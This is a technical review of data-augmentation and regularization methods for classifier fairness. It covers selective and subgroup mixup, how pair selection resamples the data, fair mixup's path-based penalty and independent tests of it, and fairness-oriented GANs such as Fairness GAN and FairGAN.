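LISA did much better than the ERM baseline and had the best result on three of the four datasets. On Waterbirds, GroupDRO, which trains directly on the worst group's loss, did slightly better at 90.6%. But LISA lowered average accuracy from 94.9% to 92.4% on CelebA and from 97.0% to 91.8% on Waterbirds.

Upweighting, which doesn't blend examples, achieved between 80% and 95% of LISA's gain over the ERM baseline, depending on the dataset. Random mixup alone slightly reduced worst-group performance on CelebA and clearly reduced it on Waterbirds. Yao and colleagues attribute LISA's remaining advantage to canceling the correlation between domain and label. They also prove that LISA has a lower worst-group error than ERM or random mixup in a simplified setting with a linear classifier, normally distributed data and a strong correlation, but the proof doesn't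 compare LISA with upweighting.

### Subgroup mixup

LISA creates its blends during training and discards them. Navarro, Little and colleagues (2023), in *Data Augmentation via Subgroup Mixup for Improving Fairness*, instead add blends to the dataset beforehand, so the method works with any classifier, including ones that don't learn in batches. A subgroup is a combination of group and label, such as female doctors. The developer chooses a source subgroup, usually the one most lacking in examples, and a target subgroup to blend it with. The algorithm then repeats these steps until it has made enough new examples:

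1. Draw a random example from the source.
2. Find its K nearest neighbors in the target, meaning the examples with the most similar features.
3. Draw λ from Beta(α, α).
4. Blend the source example with each neighbor, giving the neighbor weight λ.
5. Round the blended label and the blended group to 0 or 1, and add the results to the dataset.

The choice of target depends on the problem. If the target has the same label but belongs to the other group, the blends encourage the model to keep its prediction the same as examples shift from one group to the other, which favors demographic parity. Fair mixup uses a penalty during training for a similar purpose. If the target belongs to the same group but has the other label, the rounding sharpens the model's boundary between the labels within that group.

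Because the Beta distribution is symmetric, about half of the blends lie closer to the target, and rounding gives these the target's label and group. Making 480 blends of female and male doctors would therefore add about 240 of each. The dataset would then have about 560 male doctors and 320 female ones. The skew would fall from 0.8 to 0.64, but there would still be 240 more male doctors than female ones.

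Navarro and colleagues first tested the method on synthetic data with ten features, using random forests and small neural networks. They created three kinds of imbalance:

| Imbalance | Group 0, label 0 | Group 0, label 1 | Group 1, label 0 | Group 1, label 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One small group | 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| One scarce label | 100 | 60 | 100 | 10 |
| One scarce subgroup | 200 | 10 | 200 | 200 |

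For each kind, they doubled the dataset, trained on five random versions and measured accuracy and the demographic parity gap. When a group was small or a label scarce, subgroup mixup narrowed the gap for random forests and maintained or improved their accuracy. With one scarce subgroup, the neural network kept its accuracy under subgroup mixup. The fair mixup penalty narrowed the gap further but reduced accuracy. Copying examples and swapping their group labels produced small gaps, but accuracy fell to around 50%.

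The only real dataset covered 20,100 law students, with seven features each, and was used to predict who would pass the bar exam. The protected attribute was race, coded as white or nonwhite. Subgroup mixup gave a random forest the smallest parity gap of the methods compared, with a minor drop in accuracy. Navarro and colleagues resampled the other training sets to the same size, so the gain didn't come from having more data. But random resampling keeps the original proportions, and none of their comparisons copied examples from the scarce subgroup, so the experiments can't show whether the blending was necessary. Subgroup mixup would also be harder to apply to faces, since the nearest neighbor in pixels may just be a photograph with the same background.

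### How choosing pairs resamples the data

How pairs are selected affects how often a model sees each example, whether or not the examples are blended. Suppose a dataset has 900 images of a majority group and 100 of a minority group. Among 1,000 pairs drawn at random, about 180 would mix the two groups (2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%), 810 would be majority only and 10 would be minority only. The minority would still have 10% of the total weight, as in the original data.

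If the developer instead pairs every majority image with a minority one, the 900 pairs use each minority image nine times. Since λ averages ½, the minority receives half the total weight. Training on nine copies of each minority image would give the two groups the same weights.

| Training data | Uses of each minority image | Minority's share of total weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 original images | 1 | 10% |
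| 1,000 random pairs | 2 on average, at half weight | 10% |
| 900 cross-group pairs | 9, at half weight | 50% |
| 900 majority images and 900 minority copies, unblended | 9 | 50% |

Real imbalances can be much larger. *Intersectional Invariant Learning for Fair Deepfake Detection* (2026) uses a set of face images grouped by gender and skin tone. The largest group has about 485,000 training images and the smallest has about 4,600. Pairing every image in the largest group with one from the smallest would use each image in the smallest group about 105 times. The blends would all differ, but they would still draw on only about 4,600 different images from the smallest group.

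Teney, Wang and Abbasnejad (2023), in *Selective Mixup Helps with Distribution Shifts, But Not (Only) because of Mixup*, argue that this resampling accounts for much of what LISA and similar methods achieve. Their theorem concerns pairs with different labels. If a label makes up a share pᵢ of the data and there are C labels, its share among the partners is:

p̃ᵢ = (1 − pᵢ) / (C − 1)

The formula holds when the partner's label is equally likely to be any of the others. Subtracting 1/C, the share each label would have in a perfectly even dataset, gives:

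p̃ᵢ − 1/C = −(pᵢ − 1/C) / (C − 1)

The labels are therefore spread at least as evenly among the partners as among the first images, and more evenly across all the pairs than in the dataset. With two labels, the mix across all the pairs becomes exactly even. For example, if the labels are split 90% to 10% among the first images, they are split 10% to 90% among their partners. The same reasoning applies to pairs from different groups. Pairing images that only have to share a label, with no condition on the group, doesn't resample anything.

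### Testing the pairs without the mixing

To measure the effect of resampling, Teney and colleagues selected pairs as LISA does but put the two examples into the batch unmixed. They randomly dropped half of the examples to keep the batch size the same. Any difference from the ERM baseline then had to come from the sampling. They also compared random mixup, blended pairs under every selection rule, and ordinary resampling to equal shares of labels, domains or combinations of the two. They averaged each result over nine random seeds.

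Selective mixup had improved results on all five datasets in earlier work. Two of them, Waterbirds and a set of yearbook portraits that the model classifies as male or female, contain images. The other three are CivilComments, the titles of scientific preprints, and hospital records.

On Waterbirds, the entire gain came from resampling. The four combinations of bird and background make up 73%, 22%, 4% and 1% of the training data. Pairing images of different birds on the same background changes the shares to 38%, 13%, 13% and 36%, which removes the correlation between bird and background. This was the best selection rule, but it did no better than resampling all four combinations equally. On CivilComments, the same rule worked better without mixing, and nothing beat equal resampling.

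Mixing did help on the other three datasets. For the hospital records, it added a little to the gain from balancing the labels. For the preprint titles, it raised accuracy by roughly the same amount regardless of the sampling. The benefit was clearest for the yearbook portraits, where blending pairs with the same label beat the ERM baseline without any resampling. Combining it with equal sampling of labels produced the best result.

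In a revised version of the paper, Teney, Wang and Abbasnejad (2024) describe the effects of mixing and resampling as additive and largely independent, which implies that mixup contributes something beyond resampling. Yao and colleagues' own results support this. On three further datasets, of tissue scans, satellite images and cell images, they paired examples by label alone. LISA still improved on the ERM baseline by 2.0 to 6.8 points, although the largest gain was about the size of the variation between runs.

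Resampling can also do harm. It helped on these five datasets because the test data, or the scoring method, gave rare labels or combinations more weight than the training data did. When Teney and colleagues swapped the training and test periods of the yearbook portraits, the labels became less balanced at test time, and methods that had helped before reduced accuracy. A doctor classifier could have the same problem if it were trained on balanced pairs and then used on a population with the original imbalance. Worst-group accuracy wouldn't show this, since it doesn't depend on how common each group is.

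### Later evidence on mixing

Random mixup can change a model without any resampling, as *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) shows with a small logistic model. The label is positive in a quarter of cases when the input is −1 and in three quarters when it is 1. ERM fits these rates exactly. At an input of 0.5, it predicts a 63.4% chance of a positive label, but the blended labels there average 62.5%, so mixup favors a slightly flatter curve. The example proves that ERM and mixup have different solutions, but it has no groups and doesn't show that the flatter curve is fairer.

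*Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller, 2025) has the strongest recent results for selected blends, which are on text classifiers. Its method, InterpoLL, needs no group labels because it trains a small auxiliary model and treats the examples that model gets wrong as the minority. It then blends the internal features of each majority example with those of a minority example that has the same label. The minority example's weight is drawn uniformly at random from 0 to 0.5. Minority examples themselves are left unblended.

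On CivilComments, accuracy on minority examples was 63.5% for the ERM baseline, 66.9% for random mixup, 70.7% for LISA and 73.9% for InterpoLL. When Korakakis and colleagues reversed the direction, blending majority features into minority examples, accuracy rose for the majority and fell for the minority. The reversal also changes how much weight each group gets, so this result doesn't establish that the content of the blends matters. With 900 majority and 100 minority examples, InterpoLL would raise the minority's share of the total weight from 10% to 32.5%, and the reversed version would lower it to 7.5%. The main comparisons include several methods that upweight minority examples, but none that trains on the same pairs without mixing them.

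### The control that a test of mixup needs

A convincing test requires four training runs, each repeated with several random seeds:

| | Examples left unmixed | Examples blended |
|---|---|---|
| **Random pairs** | ERM baseline | Random mixup |
| **Selected pairs** | Resampling only | Selective mixup |

The effect of mixing is the difference between the two runs with selected pairs, and the effect of resampling is the difference between the two unmixed runs. All four runs should use the same batch size, number of updates and test set. For subgroup mixup, the resampling-only run would add unblended copies of source and target examples in the same proportions as the blends.

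Upweighting is a reasonable substitute for resampling, but the two don't always give the same result. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) compared three ways of balancing data for an image classifier: deleting examples from larger groups, repeating examples from smaller ones, and upweighting. The choice had a large effect on worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA, though average accuracy hardly changed. LISA's 1.2-point lead over upweighting on Waterbirds could therefore disappear with a different form of balancing. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) lists cross-group mixup and resampling as separate methods, but comparing them isolates the effect of mixing only if both give every group and label the same weight.

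## Fair mixup: penalizing changes in prediction between groups

Fair mixup also blends examples from different groups, but the model learns its task only from the original examples. Training uses the blends only to measure and penalize how much the model's predictions change between one group and the other. Navarro and colleagues see this as the main difference from subgroup mixup, which adds its blends to the dataset.

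*Fair Mixup* (Chuang and Mroueh, 2021) introduced the method as an improvement on gap regularization, a simpler penalty. The results below come from image classifiers and models for text and tables, not VLMs.

### Gap regularization and new data

Gap regularization adds the demographic parity gap to the usual training loss:

objective = average loss + β × |average f(x) in group 0 − average f(x) in group 1|

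f(x) is the model's score for example x, between 0 and 1, and β sets the weight given to the gap. The formula compares average scores because training needs a quantity that changes smoothly, and the share of positive decisions jumps whenever an example crosses the threshold. A larger β usually narrows the gap and reduces accuracy somewhat. The method takes little compute and is still a standard comparison, for instance in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*.

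It measures the gap only on the training examples, so a flexible model can equalize the two groups' averages there without treating new people equally. According to *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (2018), developers should expect a constraint that holds on the training set to be slightly violated on new data from the same source.

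In *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*, Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021) used chest X-rays to demonstrate a further problem with large image models. They trained a DenseNet-121 classifier to detect five conditions and added penalties for differences between men and women. The table shows the difference in AUC (the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one), averaged over the five conditions.

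| Penalty | Gap in training | Gap in validation | Gap in test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.047 |
| Equalized odds | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.087 |
| Ratio of average predictions | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.076 |
| Difference in loss | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.028 |

The unpenalized model already had almost no gap between the sexes in training, because it fitted the images of both so well. An equalized odds penalty therefore had little to correct. Two of the penalties nearly doubled the test gap, but the test set held only 234 images. On the validation set of roughly 45,000 images, the equalized odds penalty made no difference. The penalty on the difference in loss narrowed the test gap between the sexes but widened the disparities between age groups.

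The size of the training set also affects the parity gap. In *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to predict reoffending from the COMPAS records. With gap regularization for gender, the parity gap on test data was 0.056 after training on 250 people and 0.026 after training on 2,500.

### From a gap to a path

Chuang and Mroueh replace the gap with the total change in the average prediction along a path from group 0 to group 1. Take an example x₀ from group 0 and an example x₁ from group 1, and blend them:

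x(t) = (1 − t)x₀ + t x₁

As t goes from 0 to 1, the blend changes from the first example into the second. (The paper's own formula swaps the two weights, which reverses the path but doesn't alter its length.) Now average the model's score over all such pairs:

μ(t) = average of f(x(t))

At t = 0 every blend is simply an example from group 0, so μ(0) is the average score for that group. Likewise, μ(1) is the average score for group 1. The parity gap is the difference between the two ends, and by the fundamental theorem of calculus it equals the sum of all the small changes in between:

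gap = |μ(1) − μ(0)| = |∫₀¹ μ′(t) dt|

In this integral, a rise in one part of the path can cancel a fall in another. Fair mixup prevents the cancellation by taking the absolute value of the slope first:

penalty = ∫₀¹ |μ′(t)| dt

The absolute value of a sum can't exceed the sum of the absolute values, so the penalty is always at least as large as the gap. If the penalty is zero, the training gap must also be zero, but the gap can be zero even when the penalty isn't.

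Suppose a classifier gives men an average score of 0.30 for "doctor" and women an average of 0.32. The gap is only 0.02, so gap regularization would have almost no effect. But suppose the average for half-and-half blends of men and women is 0.60. Going from men to women, the average then rises by 0.30 and falls by 0.28, so the path length is 0.58 if the average changes direction only at the midpoint.

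A rise in the model's score partway between the two groups matters if new photographs differ from the training photographs. A model whose score climbs steeply as images move away from the training examples may have matched the two groups' average scores by luck. This is less likely if the score stays flat between the groups. Fair mixup might therefore work better on new data, but this argument doesn't prove that it does, and it assumes that the blends resemble the variation among real people.

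The penalty also still measures groups rather than individuals, because it averages the slopes of all the pairs before taking the absolute value. If the score rises by 0.4 along one pair's path and falls by 0.4 along another's at the same rate, the two slopes cancel out.

### Where the penalty equals the gap

For a linear model with blended pixels, the path adds nothing. If f(x) = w·x + b, then the score of a blend is the same blend of the two scores:

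f(x(t)) = (1 − t)f(x₀) + t f(x₁)

For a linear model, averaging over pairs gives μ(t) = (1 − t)μ(0) + tμ(1), a straight line with slope μ(1) − μ(0). The integral of the absolute slope is then |μ(1) − μ(0)|, which is the gap. Fair mixup can therefore improve on gap regularization only if the model is nonlinear and the average prediction changes direction somewhere along the path. If the average prediction only rises or only falls, the integral still equals the gap.

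The same reasoning applies to blended features if everything after the blending is linear. For example, if a developer trained a linear classifier on CLIP's frozen image vectors and applied the penalty to the classifier's raw scores, the method would be equivalent to gap regularization.

Chuang and Mroueh also work out what each penalty does to a classifier that is linear in some fixed set of features. With a simplified loss, squared penalties and a weight γ that keeps the classifier's weights v small, the best weights are:

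gap regularization: v = (β ddᵀ + γI)⁻¹ s

fair mixup: v = (β D + γI)⁻¹ s

The vector s is the difference between the average features of positive and negative examples, and d is the difference between the average features of the two groups. Gap regularization starts from s, the direction that separates the labels, and suppresses its component along d. The matrix D is built from the directions in which the average features of the blends move at each point of the path. Fair mixup suppresses all of these directions, not only d. When the features are the raw pixels, the average moves along d the whole way, so D equals ddᵀ and the two solutions are identical.

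### Equalized odds and feature-space versions

Penalizing the parity gap makes sense only if equal average predictions are the goal. For equalized odds, Chuang and Mroueh use one path for each label, the first from male doctors to female doctors and the second from men in other occupations to women in other occupations. The penalty is the sum of the two paths' lengths. Their equalized odds gap is also a sum of two differences, whereas many researchers use only the larger difference.

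This version may be useful for models that fit their training data perfectly. Such a model scores every doctor in the training set at 1, regardless of gender, so an ordinary equalized odds penalty is zero. Its score can still drop for blends of male and female doctors, and fair mixup penalizes that drop.

Pixel blends don't resemble real photographs, so the second variant blends internal features instead. If g is the first part of the network, the path is:

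z(t) = (1 − t)g(x₀) + t g(x₁)

The rest of the network then makes its prediction from z(t). Chuang and Mroueh cite earlier work in which blends of internal features corresponded to smooth and meaningful changes in an image. If that holds for faces, points along the path should correspond to more plausible people.

### The training loop

Calculating the integral exactly would require every pair of examples at every value of t. In practice, Chuang and Mroueh draw one t for each batch:

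1. Draw equal numbers of examples from the two groups, and pair them across groups.
2. Calculate the ordinary classification loss on these original examples.
3. Draw a single t between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and blend each pair with it.
4. For each pair, multiply the gradient of the model's score at the blend by the difference between the two examples: ∇f(x(t))·(x₁ − x₀). This gives the slope of that pair's path at t.
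5. Average the slopes, take the absolute value, multiply by β and add the result to the loss.
6. Update the model.

For equalized odds, the developer draws equal numbers of examples from all four combinations of group and label, blends only examples with the same label, and sums the penalties for the two labels.

One t per batch is enough because the penalties average out over many batches. If the path in the doctor example consists of two straight segments, batches with t below 0.5 have a penalty of 0.60 and the rest have a penalty of 0.56. The average is 0.58, the full length of the path.

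Small batches inflate the penalty. Even when the slopes average zero across all pairs, their average in one batch will usually be slightly above or below zero, and because the penalty uses the absolute value, a deviation in either direction increases it. If the slopes have a standard deviation of 0.5, this noise produces an average penalty of about 0.02 with 500 pairs and 0.09 with 20. Chuang and Mroueh used 500 examples from each group for their parity experiments on tabular data. If a dataset has very few examples from one group, filling such a batch would require repeating them.

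Step 4 requires the gradient of the score with respect to the input, so fair mixup works with neural networks but not with random forests, which have no such gradient.

### The original experiments

Chuang and Mroueh tested fair mixup on three kinds of data:

| | Adult | CelebA | Jigsaw comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Over 40,000 people in the 1994 US census | Over 200,000 celebrity photographs | 22,835 online comments |
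| Target label | Income above $50,000 | Attractive, smiling or wavy hair | Toxic |
| Groups | Men and women | Men and women | Comments that mention Black or Asian people |
| Model | Two-layer network | ResNet-18 image classifier with two extra layers | Three-layer network on features from BERT, a language model |
| What they blended | Table entries | Pixels or internal features | BERT features |

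The fair mixup paper compares its method with an ERM baseline, gap regularization and adversarial debiasing, which trains the classifier so that a second network can't predict the protected attribute from its outputs. For each fairness method, the paper varies the strength of the penalty and plots average precision against the parity or equalized odds gap. A method has a better trade-off if it has higher average precision at the same gap.

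The Adult results support fair mixup most directly because Chuang and Mroueh report both training and test performance. Gap regularization had the better trade-off on the training data, as expected, since it optimizes the gap itself. On the test data, fair mixup had the better trade-off for demographic parity and a slight advantage for equalized odds. At some settings, fair mixup also had higher average precision than the ERM baseline. Shrinking the hidden layers from 200 units to 50 changed the demographic parity results little, but the two methods then performed about equally on equalized odds.

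Two groups can have the same average score but be accepted at different rates. Suppose a model scores 60% of one group at 1 and the rest at 0, and scores everyone in the other group at 0.6. Both averages are 0.6, but a threshold of 0.5 would accept 60% of the first group and all of the second. To check for this, Chuang and Mroueh also averaged the gap over nine thresholds. Fair mixup still did best on parity and was again close to gap regularization on equalized odds.

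On CelebA, all three target labels were more common among women, who made up 65% of people labeled smiling, 77% of those labeled attractive and 82% of those labeled as having wavy hair. Fair mixup had a clearly better parity trade-off than the other methods for each label, and blending internal features improved it further. Both versions also did well on equalized odds. It is hard to say how large the advantage on images is, because the paper presents these results only as curves and describes repeated training runs only for the other two datasets.

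Among the comments, 18.8% of those that mentioned Black people were labeled toxic, compared with 6.4% of those that mentioned Asian people. Fair mixup again had the best trade-offs for both criteria. The average prediction of the other models rose and then fell along the path, much as in the doctor example. With fair mixup, the average prediction followed a nearly straight line with a small slope.

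The feature-space paths on CelebA were also almost straight, so the penalty there nearly equals the gap. Bends in the path therefore can't easily explain why blending features worked best on images. The paths in the paper come from trained models and test images, though, and they may have bent more during training. The noise in each batch's penalty could also help, because it penalizes large slopes in individual pairs even when those slopes cancel out on average.

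### An independent test on faces

In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) compared fairness methods, including fair mixup, on CelebA. They averaged results over 13 target labels, with gender as the protected attribute. Fair mixup used ResNet-18, a smaller classifier than most of the others, so they compared it with its own unpenalized baseline. Fair mixup was less accurate than this baseline for both men and women.

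This doesn't contradict Chuang and Mroueh's original curves, which showed that fair mixup lost less average precision than other methods for the same reduction in the gap. Zietlow and colleagues compared fair mixup with using no fairness method and found that it didn't improve predictions for the group with lower accuracy. Most of the other methods they tested also narrowed differences between groups while making predictions worse for everyone.

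The X-ray results support their explanation. An image classifier that makes almost no errors on its training images satisfies any fairness criterion based on error rates there, so differences between groups on new images come from how well it generalizes to each group. A penalty calculated on the training set can still reduce those differences by making the model worse overall.

Zietlow and colleagues note that demographic parity may be an exception. Even a perfect classifier has a parity gap when base rates differ between groups, so a training penalty still has a gap to reduce. The case for using fair mixup on images is therefore stronger when the aim is equal rates of positive predictions than when it is fewer errors for a disadvantaged group.

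### Many groups and a different measure

Fair mixup was designed for two groups at a time. On synthetic tabular data with one small group, Navarro and colleagues found that it narrowed a neural network's parity gap with little loss of accuracy, though subgroup mixup narrowed it more. In *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them ALL*, Halevy, Hou and Badrinath (2025) tested it on up to 81 overlapping groups, using a different definition of fairness.

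That definition is multicalibration. A model is calibrated if its scores match real frequencies, so that about 60% of the people with scores near 0.6 have the label. Multicalibration requires this within every group on a list, and the groups may overlap. Halevy and colleagues sort scores into intervals of 0.1 and calculate:

violation = largest |average score − share with the label|, over all groups and intervals

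Suppose a classifier gives 50 women scores between 0.6 and 0.7, averaging 0.63, and 20 of them are doctors. The true share of doctors is 0.40, so the violation is at least 0.23.

The 80 tasks came from US census surveys. Halevy and colleagues predicted whether people were employed and whether their income exceeded the state median, using separate datasets for the ten most populous states in each of four years. The groups were disabled people, racial groups and the disabled members of each racial group. Halevy and colleagues trained small neural networks ten times per task, using Chuang and Mroueh's architecture.

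The researchers tested four versions of fair mixup. Two used the original parity and equalized odds penalties. The other two penalized differences in average prediction error between a group and everyone else, either overall or within score intervals. When there were several groups, they averaged the largest penalties.

Each method's result averages its percentage gain in balanced accuracy, which weights positive and negative examples equally, and its percentage reduction in the worst group's calibration violation. Both are measured relative to an ERM baseline. Balanced accuracy changed by little more than 1%, so the larger results come mostly from better calibration.

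Halevy and colleagues combined the two prediction tasks with five selections of groups. All four versions of fair mixup did worse than the baseline in nine of the ten combinations. Plain mixup beat the baseline by 1.2% to 3.2% in the same nine. The exception was predicting employment with disabled people as the only group, where fair mixup gained 0.6% to 3.8% and plain mixup lost 23.2%.

### What the component tests isolate

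Halevy and colleagues tested different combinations of the balanced batches, blends and penalty that distinguish fair mixup from ordinary training. They also tested post-processing, which uses a set-aside quarter of the training data to find score corrections for each group, then applies them to later predictions. The table shows results for four of the ten combinations of task and groups, in percent relative to the baseline. "Larger groups" means disabled people, racial groups that make up more than 0.25% of the dataset, and the disabled members of those racial groups.

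| Method | Employment, all groups | Employment, disabled people | Income, larger groups | Income, disabled people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced batches only | −2.69 | 2.08 | −4.26 | −12.29 |
| Plain mixup | 2.89 | −23.20 | 1.30 | 3.20 |
| Balanced batches and same-label blends | −2.54 | 4.45 | −4.14 | −12.09 |
| Fair mixup for equalized odds | −2.26 | 1.73 | −3.58 | −11.12 |
| Fair mixup for parity | −3.41 | 3.84 | −3.39 | −10.11 |
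| Post-processing only | 8.31 | −15.28 | 9.97 | −17.82 |
| Plain mixup and post-processing | 10.36 | −29.27 | 14.22 | −11.37 |

The paper's introduction gives 14.22% as the largest improvement, but mixup alone didn't produce it. On the same task and groups, post-processing alone gained 9.97% and plain mixup alone gained 1.30%. The largest loss discussed in the paper, 12.29%, came from balanced batches without blending or a penalty.

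Most of fair mixup's losses appear as soon as the batches are balanced. Adding blends and then the fairness penalty changes the figures comparatively little, and in no consistent direction. Halevy and colleagues suggest that the model learns less about the majority when each batch is limited to as many majority examples as minority ones. The balanced versions also trained for more updates when there were more groups, which could have harmed calibration. Extra updates can't explain the 12.29% loss, because disabled people were the only group in that case and the number of updates was the same as for the baseline.

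Laakom and colleagues found that balancing had the opposite effect on a different measure. With gap regularization and 2,500 training examples, drawing half of each COMPAS batch from each gender reduced the test parity gap from 0.026 to 0.003. Whether balanced batches help therefore depends partly on whether the goal is parity or calibration.

These goals can conflict. In the example dataset, 57% of the men and 18% of the women are doctors, so a calibrated model must give the two groups average scores of about 0.57 and 0.18. A parity penalty pushes the averages together. If they were equal, at least one would be wrong by at least 19 points. A method that aims at parity will therefore tend to score badly on multicalibration even when it works as intended. But this conflict can't be the whole explanation, because the two versions that penalized differences in prediction error also lost.

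### How firm the tabular results are

The worst-group violation is a noisy measure when groups are tiny. The smallest group averaged about 30 people in each dataset before the training-test split. A score interval could easily contain only one test subject, and if that person lacks the label and scores 0.67, the violation is 0.67. For employment, the baseline's worst violation averaged 0.674 with all groups, but only 0.121 when disabled people were the only group.

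The paper's tables also disagree in places. In six of the ten combinations, the appendix gives plain mixup almost the same average violation as the baseline, although the main results imply clear changes. For employment with disabled people, the appendix lists both violations as 0.121, which is hard to reconcile with a loss of 23.2%. In five combinations, the fair mixup version designed for multicalibration has a lower average violation than the baseline, yet the main results show a loss. Some discrepancy is possible because averaging percentage changes over 40 datasets isn't the same as comparing two averages. The general warning about fair mixup with many small groups is more reliable than the exact gains and losses.

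### Why images may behave differently

Halevy and colleagues chose tabular data so that the method of turning images or text into features wouldn't affect the comparison, and left vision and language to future work. There are several reasons to expect different results on photographs.

Census tables contain many categories, such as the 531 occupations in the income data, and there is no meaningful point 30% of the way from a nurse to an electrician. The tables also list race, sex and disability in separate columns, so a path between groups directly changes the entry that defines the group. In a photograph, the signs of gender or race are spread over many pixels and mixed with lighting, pose and background.

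The tabular networks were also too shallow for feature-space blending, the version that worked best on CelebA. Chuang and Mroueh blended only the inputs for Adult because they didn't expect a two-layer network to form meaningful internal features. Halevy and colleagues also blended table entries, so their results don't show how well feature-space blending works in a deep image network.

The number and size of the groups differ too. When gender is the protected attribute, CelebA has two large groups, which is closer to the one case where fair mixup helped on the census data. In that case, the single group was disabled people, who made up about 15% of the employment records. On the income records, every version of fair mixup lost at least 10% with the same single group, which made up 7% of the records. Splitting photographs by gender, race and age would produce many groups far smaller than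 that, and the CelebA experiments give no evidence that fair mixup would work better on them than it did on tables.

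## Training a GAN to supply underrepresented groups

Mixup can only combine photographs that a developer already has. A GAN can generate new ones, such as extra photographs of female doctors, but ordinary training teaches it to reproduce the dataset's group proportions. Between 2018 and 2022, researchers published several methods to avoid this and tested them on image or tabular classifiers, not VLMs. These methods are now mostly of historical interest because diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise step by step, have largely replaced GANs for this work.

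### Fairness GAN

Sattigeri, Hoffman and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness GAN*, put fairness into the generator's objective. Their generator takes a latent vector and a group, and produces both an image and a target label. The discriminator has four outputs. Two estimate whether the image is real and whether the image and label form a real pair. The other two, which act as an auxiliary classifier, predict the group from the image and from the label. The generator minimizes:

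L(pair) + L(image) − L(group from image) + L(group from label)

Each L is the average log-probability that the discriminator assigns to the correct answer on generated examples. The generator therefore learns to make images that look real and clearly belong to the requested group, with labels that don't help predict the group. If the labels are independent of the group, both groups have the same rate of positive labels, which is demographic parity. The equal opportunity variant applies the last term only to examples with positive labels.

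The method needs group and target labels for the training images, though some can lack the target label. One test used 1,501 photographs of soccer players, labeled by skin tone and by how often referees had penalized them. Sattigeri and colleagues added CelebA faces that had only skin tone labels.

In the main test, on CelebA, the target label was "attractive" and the protected attribute was gender. Classifiers trained on real or generated images then labeled real ones:

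| Training images | Error rate | Difference in error rates (points) | Demographic parity gap (points) | DEO (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 20.2% | 4.5 | 50 | 29.1 |
| Fairness GAN, demographic parity | 29.1% | 2.6 | 39 | 22.5 |
| Fairness GAN, equal opportunity | 26.6% | 5.1 | 40 | 22.5 |

The paper uses "demographic parity" to mean the difference in error rates. The parity gaps in the table, calculated from its published error rates, shrink modestly, but accuracy falls substantially. Sattigeri and colleagues didn't test an ordinary GAN, so it isn't clear how much of that drop came from the fairness terms and how much from training only on artificial 64-pixel images.

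Another problem is that the demographic parity variant gave the average male face fuller lips and a less defined jawline. When skin tone was the protected attribute, both variants made the groups' skin tones more alike. Because this lightens dark-skinned faces, a developer can't use the generator to get more of them.

### FairGAN and its second discriminator

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *FairGAN*, worked with tables instead of images. Their generator takes a latent vector and a group, and produces the other entries x̂ and the target label ŷ. One discriminator, D₁, separates real rows from generated ones. Another, D₂, sees a generated row without its group and learns to identify the group. The objective is:

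V = V₁(G, D₁) + λV₂(G, D₂)

V₂ = E[log D₂(x̂, ŷ) | group 1] + E[log(1 − D₂(x̂, ŷ)) | group 0]

V₁ is the usual GAN objective. Both discriminators maximize V and the generator minimizes it, so the generator learns to produce realistic rows whose group D₂ can't predict. A larger λ gives fairness more weight relative to realism. Every training row needs a group and a target label.

The data were the Adult census records, with income above $50,000 as the target label and gender as the protected attribute. The table shows the gap in positive labels within each training set and how well a linear classifier trained on that set performed on real people's records.

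| Training data | Gap in the data (points) | Classifier's parity gap (points) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 19.9 | 17.8 | 84.7% |
| Ordinary GAN | 18.0 | 17.1 | 83.6% |
| GAN with gender assigned at random | 0.3 | 15.8 | 83.4% |
| FairGAN | 4.1 | 4.6 | 82.2% |

Assigning gender at random made the dataset look almost perfectly fair, but the classifier trained on it was nearly as biased as before because other entries, such as marital status, still carried information about gender. FairGAN also weakened those links. A linear classifier that guessed gender from the other entries had an average error rate of 15% on the real data and 39% on FairGAN's data. However, FairGAN's 4.6-point gap varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 4.2 points across five generated datasets.

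The same objective would work poorly for photographs. D₂ penalizes any visible sign of gender, so the generator would tend to produce doctors whose gender can't be identified. FairGAN also samples groups in their original proportions, so by default it doesn't increase the smaller group's share.

### Learning from a small balanced dataset

Web images rarely come with demographic labels. Choi, Grover and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision*, avoided the need for them by using two datasets, a large biased one and a smaller reference set with the desired balance. Their method has three steps:

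1. Train a classifier to estimate c(x), the probability that image x comes from the reference set, using equal numbers from both sets.
2. Give each image in the biased set the weight w(x) = c(x) / (1 − c(x)), and each reference image a weight of 1.
3. Train a GAN on both sets, multiplying each image's loss by its weight.

Suppose women make up 90% of the biased set and half of the reference set. A perfect classifier would give each man in the biased set a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each woman a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. Men and women would then have equal total weight, although nobody had labeled their gender.

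Choi and colleagues tested this on CelebA with BigGAN, a large image generator, and reference sets between 10% and 100% of the size of the biased set. They measured how far the group shares in the generated images were from those in the reference set. Compared with a GAN that weighted every image equally, their GAN reduced this distance by an average of 49% when the biased set was 90% female and 24% when it was 80% female. With four groups, defined by gender and black hair, the reduction was 33%. Image quality fell slightly. A GAN trained on the reference set alone produced no recognizable faces.

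They also added 135,000 generated faces to a biased training set for an attractiveness classifier. This version of the GAN needed attractiveness labels as well. The reported parity measure fell from 0.038 to 0.002, and accuracy fell from 79% to 75%. An equally weighted GAN reduced the measure only to 0.032. The paper defines the measure as a difference between two classifiers without saying which two, so it may not be an ordinary parity gap.

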